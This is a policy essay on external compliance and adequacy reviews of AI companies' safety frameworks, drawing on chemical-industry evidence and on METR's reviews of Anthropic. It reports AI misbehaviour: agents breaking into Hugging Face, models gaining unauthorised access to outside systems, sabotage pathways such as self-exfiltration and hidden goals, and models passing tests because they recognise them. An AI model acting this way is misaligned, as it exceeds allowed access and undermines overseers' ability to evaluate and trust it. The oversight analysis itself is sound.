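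Their own study covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated the effect of Responsible Care separately from the effect of being the kind of company that joins. Suppose local political pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining the programme then costs Dow less, so its plant in Louisiana is more likely to end up in it for reasons unrelated to pollution in Louisiana. The researchers based their estimate on such differences.

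They found that membership did not reduce plants' pollution per employee. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxic air pollution per employee was 7–9% higher than that of comparable non-members, a difference larger than the average plant's yearly decline of 6%. A trade association could still have claimed success with a simple, accurate comparison, because between 1990 and 2000 pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year among members and by only 2.6% a year among non-members.

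A simple comparison between AI companies that commission compliance reviews and those that don't could mislead in the same way.

### Adding an outside check

Starting in 2005, Responsible Care required members to obtain third-party certification. This change is the closest thing in another industry to a test of compliance reviews, because it added an outside check to a code the industry had written for itself.

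Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, analysed emissions from 821 chemical plants between 1996 and 2010, comparing plants in a voluntary programme to reduce pollution with those outside it. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average.

Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied accidents over the same years at 1,136 facilities owned by 566 firms. They compared the change in the likelihood and severity of accidents at members' facilities after 2005 with the change at non-members' facilities, which removes any trend that affected both groups equally. The estimated average effect of certification was again statistically insignificant.

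These results are discouraging for supporters of compliance reviews, but they do not show that certification was useless. An average can hide improvements at some plants, and serious accidents may be too rare for even a large sample to reveal a modest change. The studies also measured emissions and accidents, not how closely plants followed the requirements. If the certifiers were checking requirements like those in the earlier codes, which called for activities but not particular results, a plant could have followed them more closely without polluting less. Similarly, Norvik could pass its compliance review with a biology test that measures the wrong thing.

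King is more optimistic about outside checks. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he writes that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from non-governmental organisations or the threat of government regulation. He also considers clear and impartial evaluation necessary, and notes that the more successful programmes often use third parties to provide it. He says his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. The later studies give that claim little support on average emissions and accidents, but they are compatible with his broader argument, because an impartial check may be necessary without being enough.

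### Why some companies follow through

Some companies carry out their voluntary commitments, and the behaviour of regulators helps to explain which ones. In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied US industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to find out when a commitment to self-regulate improved compliance with the law rather than remaining symbolic.

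Facilities were more likely to follow through if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also if they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. The first result fits the deterrence model, but the second complicates it. A company that makes a promise under threat may mainly want the threat to go away, and the promise is enough to achieve that. If a company volunteers, it may already have staff who believe in the commitment, and close supervision gives them an argument to use with reluctant colleagues. This interpretation goes a little beyond the data, which are observational.

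Facilities with a poor record were significantly less likely to follow through. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short found a similar pattern among facilities that had committed to policing themselves. On average, these facilities had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators scrutinised them less. Both effects were clear among facilities with clean records, but the researchers found no evidence of either among those with worse records.

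If AI companies behave in the same way, a voluntary review would help most at the companies that already take their frameworks seriously. Those companies still make mistakes worth correcting. But the companies most likely to break an important promise would benefit least from a review they had chosen and could ignore. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can draw on a company's own motivation but cannot replace deterrence.

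### What accompanied the improvements

Conduct improved most clearly where the state did the checking.

| Setting | Who checked | What backed the rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Californian workplaces | State inspectors | Law | 9.4% fewer injuries |
| Dangerous US workplaces | Federal inspectors | Law | 3% fewer serious injuries, just short of statistical significance |
| Clean Air Act facilities that promised to regulate themselves | Regulators, more closely in some places than in others | Law | More follow-through under heavy surveillance |
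| Responsible Care to 2001 | The companies themselves | Pressure from other members | No reduction in pollution due to the programme |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside certifiers | Compulsory certification for members | No discernible average effect on emissions or accidents |

The pattern suggests that penalties matter, but five sets of results from different industries can't prove it. Government inspectors also differ from private certifiers in training and legal powers, and employers may take them more seriously. And dangerous machinery may be easier to fix than a chemical process.

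The effect of repeat visits is harder to isolate. An employer who has just been inspected may expect another inspection, and that expectation could explain part of the lasting reduction in injuries, but neither workplace study tested its effect separately. Responsible Care required a new self-assessment every year, which shows that repeating a review accomplishes little when companies review themselves.

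The evidence on publicity is also mixed. The US government collected emissions figures from both members and non-members of Responsible Care, so outsiders could compare plants regardless of membership. The studies therefore show that membership added little to whatever pressure those figures created, but they don't show how a company would respond if a reviewer publicly named the promises it had broken.

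Voluntary compliance reviews of AI companies lack most of what accompanied the improvements measured in other industries. Anthropic's promised annual review would be repeated, but its policy does not penalize a bad result, delay a release or require publication. In the deterrence model, that resembles the private finding that costs Norvik 5 units. METR's adequacy reviews of Anthropic are repeated and public, but they do not check adherence. Brundage and colleagues write that an audit needs meaningful standards to check and "strong incentives to comply" with them, a condition that voluntary reviews do not meet.

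The voluntary reviews can still be useful, because preparation, discovery and escalation can all work without penalties, and ordinary oversights probably outnumber deliberate breaches. An AI company could also add consequences of its own at little expense, for example by committing to publish any conclusion the reviewer reaches, or by delaying a release after a serious finding until the reviewer accepts the fix.

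### When checking makes things worse

A review can raise a company's recorded adherence while leaving the public less safe. Homewood and colleagues warn that reviews may become "mere box-ticking exercises" if the commitments are so vague that almost any conduct satisfies them. For example, a company could meet one Responsible Care code by saving office paper, and a reviewer could truthfully confirm that it had reduced its waste.

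Precise commitments may also lead staff to move effort from other safety work to whatever the reviewer checks. Suppose Norvik's safety team spends 100 hours a month keeping records and 300 on unscripted attempts to defeat its own filters. The framework requires the records but not the attacks. Before the review, the team moves 100 hours from the attacks to the records. Norvik's score rises from 34 to 39 commitments kept out of 40, but the team spends a third less time on the work most likely to reveal an unknown weakness.

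None of the studies of inspections or Responsible Care measured this kind of shift directly. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found higher pollution in some of their estimates. This could have happened because members relaxed once they had the programme's good reputation, but it could have other causes.

Reviews can also damage the evidence they depend on. Homewood and colleagues point out that staff may move sensitive discussions to channels that a reviewer cannot trace. If Norvik's engineers stop writing down their doubts about the biology filter, both the reviewer and Norvik's managers lose a warning. Staff have more reason to hide problems when a finding can delay a release, so a consequence that discourages deliberate breaches may also discourage people from reporting accidental ones. A company could reduce this conflict by being more lenient about lapses that staff report promptly than about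 those the reviewer uncovers.

Shifts of effort are easier to prevent if staff can't predict everything the reviewer will examine. The reviewer could announce most checks in advance, to give the company a reason to prepare, and choose the rest at random during the visit. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should be able to set their own measures instead of only confirming the ones the company selected. At Norvik, a reviewer with that freedom could ask how many hours the team had spent attacking its own filters before and after learning the review date.

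## What reviews have found and changed at AI companies

The public usually learns that an AI company has broken a promise in its safety framework when outsiders compare a published promise with a published date, or when the company admits the lapse. Neither requires a compliance reviewer, but outsiders see very little of what happens inside the company, and the company can admit only the lapses it has noticed.

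### Lapses that came to light without a compliance review

Outsiders have mostly caught AI companies failing to publish documents when they had promised to. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests and limits. Journalists noticed the omission. Google replied that the release was experimental, and published a card about three weeks later. In February 2025, xAI promised to replace its draft framework within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May that xAI had missed the deadline, and the company published the finished framework in August.

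The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI in February 2026 was more serious and is harder to settle. The group alleged that OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required for a model with such strong cyber abilities. OpenAI disputed this, saying the requirement applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. Anyone can see that a deadline has passed, but a reviewer of this accusation would have to decide what the framework meant and examine evidence about the model's autonomy, much of which only OpenAI holds.

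Outsiders can also confirm that a company kept a promise. Anthropic's RSP allows 30 days between the end of the period a Risk Report covers and the report's publication. The August 2026 report covered the period to 15 July and came out on 14 August, exactly 30 days later, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

In the same report, Anthropic disclosed a lapse that outsiders had almost no chance of finding. Its models run with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not work on the platforms where contractors converse with the models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the models this way and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, and Anthropic now thinks many of the vendors could not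 have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations left no record to review. Anthropic later used another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, to scan every message people had sent on the platforms in those months. The scan flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which testers tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 from the exercises, and found no clear misuse.

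Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk. But it also concluded that other similar problems it didn't know about were more likely than it had thought. It corrected its February Risk Report, which had not considered the contractor platforms, and now says that the risk in February was "low" rather than "very low".

Whether the gap broke the RSP depends on whether the promised protections had to cover contractors. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy allows exemptions from the filters for "trusted users", a term that only loosely fits 50,000 people whom other companies had vetted. But that version took effect in July 2026, after the gap had closed, so a compliance reviewer would have to judge the company against earlier versions.

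An adequacy reviewer who relied on the February report would have missed the problem, because Anthropic did not know about it when it wrote the report. A compliance reviewer might have caught it by listing every place where people can use the model and sending a test question to each, the kind of check that would expose a missing filter at Norvik. That would have worked only if the reviewer compiled the list independently, because Anthropic's account of the risk left the platforms out.

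An outside tip exposed a second problem on the same platforms in April 2026. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable, running without the biological filters. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had been open for several weeks.

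### Whether the promised reviews have appeared

As of its 26 May 2026 update, Anthropic's policy page, the natural place to publish the result of a compliance review, included no outside reviewer's findings on the company's adherence to its RSP. Anthropic had promised 19 months earlier to commission a review about once a year. The page did include the company's October 2024 self-review, a summary of each revision, and a new procedure that lets staff ask informally whether something might violate the RSP. When Zinner checked the page in November for a different purpose, its latest dated entry was the August Risk Report.

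Anthropic may have carried out the review without publishing it, because its policy does not require publication. G42, which promised annual external reviews, could also do so without publishing them. It announced that promise in February 2025, before any review under its new framework could have taken place, so the announcement is not evidence of whether one followed. It is unconfirmed whether either company has kept its public promise.

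### Conclusions accepted, arguments criticised

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk assessments are public, but they are adequacy reviews, not compliance reviews. The first was the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, published in March 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.6. Sabotage here means a model acting on its own in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had described eight ways this could happen, including planting flaws in safety research, corrupting its successors' training data, and copying itself out of the company. METR read the unredacted report and a draft of Anthropic's internal critique of it, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions.

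METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It graded the reasoning separately and found significant problems in Anthropic's case on three of the eight pathways, though none that would overturn the conclusion. It was uncertain about one of Anthropic's main claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide dangerous goals from its testers.

METR objected mainly that the model might have behaved well in tests because it could tell they were tests, and that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed some minor misbehaviour METR knew about. Anthropic also had little evidence of what the model could not do, and relied mainly on a small survey of its own employees.

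METR's questions also exposed a problem with an experiment in which Anthropic had tested how well Opus 4.6 could complete a suspicious side task without attracting attention. Anthropic told METR in private correspondence that the experiment had methodological flaws and that the model was probably worse at this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model, but thought it slightly more likely that the other experiments had undetected faults.

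METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Nobody has that evidence when deciding whether to release a model, so a reviewer giving an opinion at that point might have been less reassuring.

Anthropic sent METR a revised report on 3 March, which METR reviewed separately. METR (2026) expected the public version to be updated to match. Anthropic's argument was better documented after the review, but METR did not report that Anthropic had changed how it trained, tested or released models.

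METR's next review of an Anthropic risk assessment, in May, was harsher. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had again relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. In its summary, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no.

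METR also found a gap in Anthropic's argument, which focused on whether a model could fully automate AI research. A model could speed up that research to a dangerous degree long before it could automate all of it.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It probably would have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May it also had the results of its own tests, and nobody had publicly reported that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field.

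METR published two versions of this review, one of the section as it first received it and one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR advised people to read the original review, which is sensible because the updated one alone would not show the public how good Anthropic's argument was when the company first published it.

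The October 2026 review covered misalignment risk. Anthropic had raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" in August after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. It said its arguments would probably still support "very low", so the new rating reflected uncertainty.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They made minor changes after Anthropic commented on a draft, but kept their conclusions. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the reviewers questioned Anthropic's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

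Anthropic had already had its own model, Mythos 5, review the same section before publication. It gave the model access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and had it look for omissions in the draft. The review took 24 minutes. The resulting text described the section as candid overall but criticised part of it as more reassuring than the full record supported. It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping material out of training data had failed repeatedly, and criticised Anthropic for completely redacting one informative incident. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them with the report, but said it would have addressed the first two in more detail with more time.

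The exercise suggests what Jurkovic and colleagues could have gained from wider access, although a company's own product is not an independent reviewer. Someone who has only the Risk Report can criticise its argument but cannot compare it with the company's Slack messages.

In all these reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low but found fault with the argument for that conclusion. Counting only the conclusions METR rejected would therefore greatly understate how much it criticised. The simplest explanation for the pattern is that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, so even a weak argument could still have a correct conclusion. As models improve, weak arguments will become less reliable.

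### Two years of progress in one

METR later did a much larger project on the gap it had identified in May, which was AI speeding up research without fully automating it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave them internal data, including test scores for unreleased models, and let them interview its staff.

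METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. The estimate drew on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

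Access to internal models made a difference to this result. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the overall pace had not changed. The three newest internal models, which finished training between July and October, made that much harder to argue. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a large acceleration, so they were not simply confirming their existing beliefs.

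METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused the speed-up. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Staff who used the strongest internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, but the caution METR had urged about surveys in May applies to this figure too.

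Scripps News reports that METR also warned that the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not to messier work. Anthropic might have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent figures look better. METR's researchers disagreed on some points. The public cannot assess most of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

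This assessment resembled a model evaluation, except that METR was measuring a company's rate of progress. It was neither a compliance review nor an adequacy review. On the same day, METR published an adequacy review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August Risk Report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. Anthropic had written in August that its leading indicators pointed to less than a twofold speed-up.

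Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the RSP, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He did not dispute the estimate, though he said it was hard to measure exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood in relation to the RSP, along with new safety and security measures.

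### Comparing the finding with the RSP's threshold

A doubled rate of progress can meet the RSP's threshold for automated AI research, but only if the other conditions in the definition also hold. METR's evidence fits some of the definition's conditions better than others.

| Condition in the RSP | METR's evidence | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is, or will be, twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI | About twice the earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 | Uncertain, because METR compared two periods, not progress with and without AI |
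| Progress is also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress without such help, over at least three generations of models | Benchmark scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025 | Just short, with 2 well inside the margin of error |
| Automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling | AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up | Met |
| Continuing the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration | No convincing evidence of significant bottlenecks within 12 months | Probably met |

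The first condition is harder to meet than it looks. Suppose Anthropic used to make one unit of progress a year and now makes two. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra unit, Anthropic would make 1.2 units without it. The current rate is therefore about 1.7 times (2 ÷ 1.2) what it would be without AI. At the top of METR's range, where Anthropic makes three units, the same calculation gives about 2.1 times. The result would be higher if AI was already making a significant difference before October 2025, because the old rate would then include some of AI's contribution.

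Informed people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought that it appeared to have done so already. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report. METR called it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from the private Risk Report. That figure is so close to 2 that a small change in method could alter the answer. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by then.

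Anthropic's own position changed within about two weeks, in successive versions of its share prospectus. On 26 October, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The determination that it had met the threshold followed on 10 November.

Anthropic's determination rested partly on expectations of future models, but the company did not say which models it meant or how much acceleration it expected from them. METR could not provide these details because the material Anthropic had redacted included forecasts for future models. By 12 November, Zinner had found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. In the prospectus, Anthropic said that it was still evaluating the implications and would report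 further. It is unclear whether the company has since published the full analysis that McCandlish promised.

METR helped to establish whether the threshold was close, but a compliance reviewer would also ask what the company had to do and when. For example, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has already analysed publicly. For each of the three internal models, the reviewer would ask for a dated record of whether Anthropic had made that determination. If it had, the reviewer could check whether the analysis was published within 30 days. METR did not need to check this deadline to assess how much AI was accelerating research.

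### Reviews after an incident

On 26 August 2026, METR published a brief investigation of a July incident in which AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. METR examined how the agents behaved, reasoned and cooperated during the break-in.

METR studied the agents' conduct rather than the company's, so this was not a compliance review either. A compliance reviewer would have checked what precautions OpenAI's framework required for such a test, who had approved the test, and whether staff had responded to warnings as required. The company could have followed every rule and still suffered the attack, or broken several rules unrelated to it.

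In November, OpenAI agreed to let METR look for misbehaviour during training, which gave outside researchers a chance to notice problems before an attack. But OpenAI's chief executive had already promised in September to bring in outside evaluators, when other AI companies were under similar pressure, so METR's investigation may not have been the main reason for the agreement.

The best evidence that a review changed something comes from Anthropic. On 30 July 2026, the company disclosed that its models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts.

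Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's earlier search missed some transcripts. Staff came across them in August while gathering material to share with METR. The transcripts included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. The wider search found no further incidents of similar or greater severity.

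Anthropic discovered the mistake itself, because it was preparing to show its records to METR. This is one case, and it concerned a search for incidents, not adherence to the RSP. But it is direct evidence from the company that preparing for outside scrutiny can uncover a problem that an internal search missed.

### Why the order of events proves little

On 30 November 2026, less than four weeks after METR published its assessment, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) also reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop future models, with an exception for safety work. Both changes are expensive, and they address the danger that METR had described.

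METR's review may not have caused these changes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress on 12 September, when METR was still gathering data. He said the delay was meant to improve the new model's security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted it. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it legal and commercial reasons to take a visible risk seriously. Any of these reasons could have been enough, or METR's findings could have been the deciding factor.

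The publication dates can also be misleading. Anthropic received METR's full report before the public did, because it had to decide what to redact. The change to the prospectus on 2 November came before METR published, but Anthropic may already have known the findings. When a company makes a change before a review is published, outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it was responding to the findings or acting on its own.

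The same difficulty affects most of the changes that followed METR's work.

| Later change at Anthropic | Possible contribution from METR | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| It revised the Opus 4.6 sabotage report | METR's questions and criticisms | Its own internal critique of the report |
| It used leading indicators of AI progress in the August Risk Report | METR had recommended such evidence in May | Its clearest tests no longer registered improvements, so it needed other evidence |
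| It found a fourth cybersecurity incident | Staff were preparing transcripts for METR | Little, though a later and wider search might have found it anyway |
| It determined that it had met the threshold for automated research | METR estimated that progress had doubled | Its own estimates had already reached 1.5 times or more |
| It delayed training the next model | METR found no clear bottleneck that would slow progress | Amodei had already called for a slowdown |

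Companies also tend to invite reviewers when they already expect something to change. McCandlish said Anthropic began the work with METR earlier in the year because it anticipated further acceleration. A company that foresees a problem may arrange a review and also prepare its own response, so the response will come after the review even if the review didn't cause it.

METR's November assessment covered only Anthropic, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November without a comparable delay. This comparison doesn't show whether the assessment caused Anthropic's delay, because Google also differs from Anthropic in its finances, leaders and views on how fast to proceed, any of which could explain the difference.

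Companies also copy one another. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei on how he encourages this. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If OpenAI or Google adopted a safeguard that METR had recommended to Anthropic, they might have done so to compete for staff.

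Better records would make it easier to credit reviewers for the changes they prompted. When Anthropic clarified its threshold for automated research in April 2026, it said that readers had pointed out the ambiguity, so outside comments clearly mattered. For reviews, Anthropic could reply to each recommendation in writing and state whether it had already planned the change, with a dated internal plan as evidence. For example, if METR recommended a better staff survey in May but Anthropic had already scheduled one in March, METR should get little credit for the survey, even if Anthropic carried it out in June.

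## What a published review lets an outsider conclude

Suppose the biology filter at an invented company, Norvik, was off for three weeks in March. Norvik announces that an independent firm has confirmed its compliance with its safety framework. A customer who reads the announcement can't tell which version of the framework the firm used, which months it examined, or whether it learned that the filter had been off. The firm may have answered all these questions in a report that only Norvik's directors received.

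### What the report has to state

Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure for audit reports that covers the scope, level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They also want auditors to disclose financial relationships and state the conditions under which their findings hold. METR has asked AI companies to allow openness about limits on evaluators' access, according to Reuters. A compliance review that followed these proposals would include roughly eight statements.

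| Statement | What Norvik's reviewer might write | What a reader might wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | "We checked the 40 commitments in version 2, using the pass rules in the appendix." | "Compliant" means "safe" |
| Period | "1 January to 31 December" | The report covers the model Norvik released the following February |
| Evidence seen | "Approvals for all eight releases, 59 of 4,000 flagged conversations, and 14 interviews" | The reviewer checked everything |
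| Evidence refused | "Norvik withheld its lawyers' file on the March outage." | There was nothing else to see |
| Level of confidence | "High for the approvals, moderate for the filter, because Norvik supplied the list of products" | Every finding is equally solid |
| Exceptions | "Norvik broke two commitments, on these dates." | An overall pass means no breaches |
| Reviewer's interests | "Norvik paid us $3 million and may hire us again." | The reviewer had nothing to lose |
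| Expiry | "The filter finding lapses when Norvik adds a product." | Last year's finding describes today's products |

A company has the most to gain from leaving its refusals to share evidence out of a published review. Norvik may have a good legal reason to keep its lawyers' file private. But if the review doesn't mention the refusal, readers won't know to ask what happened in March and will assume the reviewers found no problems.

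The review also needs to describe each exception, because a score of 38 out of 40 could mean that Norvik sent two staff surveys late, or that it released a model without its filters and failed to tell the board. Similarly, a single grade for the whole review, such as an AI Assurance Level, can hide the fact that the reviewer saw a signature but accepted a product list on trust.

METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 twice. It dated the version that each review covered and explained in an appendix how the reviews differed, so a reader can match each criticism to the text it concerned.

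### From silence to a detailed report

Homewood and colleagues list five disclosure options for a compliance review. The conclusions in the right-hand column are inferences.

| What the company discloses | What an outsider can conclude |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Very little, since there may have been a good review, a bad one or none |
| That a review took place | Somebody looked, with an unknown result |
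| A summary report | The overall result and perhaps the main breaches, without the evidence |
| A detailed report with follow-up actions | Which promises the company broke, how the reviewer knows, and what the company has agreed to fix |
| Different information for different audiences | It depends on the version, though people with the full report can object if the public one misleads |

None of the paper's three packages would give the public the detailed report. In the minimalist package, the company only acknowledges the review in public. In the more ambitious package, it publishes the overall result and privately gives key stakeholders a summary report. In the comprehensive package, it publishes the summary report and shares the detailed results privately.

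This caution is reasonable. A full account of how a filter failed could help somebody get around it, and staff may speak less freely if their words might be published. Homewood and colleagues also warn that an inaccurate review could damage a company's reputation, and a mistake is harder to undo once the report is public.

Saying only that a review took place is probably too little, because many readers will take "we had an independent review" to mean "we passed". Norvik could also publish the list of commitments, the result for each and the planned repairs without revealing much that would help an attacker. The list of repairs is especially useful a year later. If Norvik has promised to test every product's filter by 1 June, anyone can ask in July whether it did.

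The public summary may also be more flattering than the full report. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board, executives and, in some cases, regulators, who could all notice a mismatch. Homewood and colleagues suggest giving employees a lightly redacted version under a non-disclosure agreement. Employees are well placed to spot a misleading summary, but the agreement should let them report it to the reviewer. It would help even more if the reviewer wrote the public summary.

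### How far a clean report should move a reader

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 70% chance that Norvik kept its commitments. How much a clean report should raise that figure depends on how often the reviewer passes companies that kept their commitments and how often it passes companies that didn't.

If the outsider's 70% estimate is right, 700 of every 1,000 companies that look just like Norvik from outside complied and 300 did not. A lenient reviewer passes 95% of the compliant companies, which is 665, and 60% of the noncompliant ones, which is 180. Of the 845 clean reports, 665 are for compliant companies, so a clean report should raise the outsider's belief that Norvik complied from 70% to about 79%.

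A strict reviewer also passes 665 compliant companies but only 15% of the others, or 45. Now 665 of 710 clean reports are correct, and the outsider's belief should rise to about 94%. In general, if *p* is the belief before the report, *a* the share of compliant companies that pass and *b* the share of noncompliant companies that pass, the belief after a clean report is

*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

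If the outsider thinks Norvik's reviewer is equally likely to be the lenient one or the strict one, a clean report should raise the outsider's belief to about 86%. A sceptic who starts at 30% should end at about 73% after a clean report from the strict reviewer, but at only 40% after one from the lenient one. These inputs are all invented. Nobody knows the error rates of compliance reviews of AI companies, so a reader cannot calculate the right figure for a real report.

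The Gujarat experiment suggests how high *b* can get. Auditors under the old system reported only 7% of plants as over the particle limit, compared with 59% in the repeat measurements. Even if every plant they reported was over the limit, the auditors passed 52 of every 59 violators, or 88%. With *b* at 88%, a clean report would raise a 70% belief to only about 72%.

The same arithmetic shows why it matters whether a company acknowledges a review. Suppose outsiders know that the strict reviewer examined Norvik, and that Norvik would publish a clean report but withhold a bad one. If Norvik then publishes nothing, their belief should fall from 70% to about 12%. If they don't know whether Norvik was reviewed, and half of such companies never are, its silence should lower their belief only to about 57%. A company that might fail therefore has a reason to keep the review itself secret.

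The example treats compliance as all or nothing, which is crude for a framework with 40 commitments, and it leaves adequacy out entirely.

### Redactions and vetoes

Even a detailed report may reach the public with pieces missing. Anthropic allows itself to redact Risk Reports for reasons that include legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and personal privacy. In version 3.4 of its RSP, Anthropic therefore asks its outside reviewers to address four points about the redactions without revealing what is under them:

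- the general nature and extent of the missing material
- whether they agree with the company's stated reasons
- whether the redactions strike a reasonable balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's interest in transparency
- whether any missing passage is material to their disagreements with the report

The last point is probably the most useful to readers, who can then tell whether they are missing part of a dispute or only a supplier's name. METR (2025) had already made this kind of judgement about Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, finding the redactions "justified on balance".

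Besides deciding what to remove from its own report, a company may control what the reviewer publishes. In their October 2026 review, Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to redact any part of the text. They said there were no redactions.

There is no particular reason to doubt a published review's account of how it was conducted, but that account can only describe a review that the company allowed to appear. If Anthropic had vetoed a harsher one, the public might never have heard of it. A reader who wants to know how often a reviewer criticises its clients would need a list of the reviews it started as well as those it published.

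The veto also fits poorly with Anthropic's RSP, which lets external reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. Anthropic may still have followed its policy, because the policy requires a full external review only in certain cases, such as when the LTBT requests one, and METR's October review may not have been one of them. A compliance reviewer would need to find out whether the LTBT had asked for it.

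Jurkovic and colleagues had started work under older terms and expected the terms of later reviews to differ. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open during the negotiations. Anthropic's October agreement on embedded evaluators gives it no veto over METR's findings.

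But a company without a veto can still remove much of a report. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on how much AI was accelerating the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the version published in November, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but warned that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing their content.

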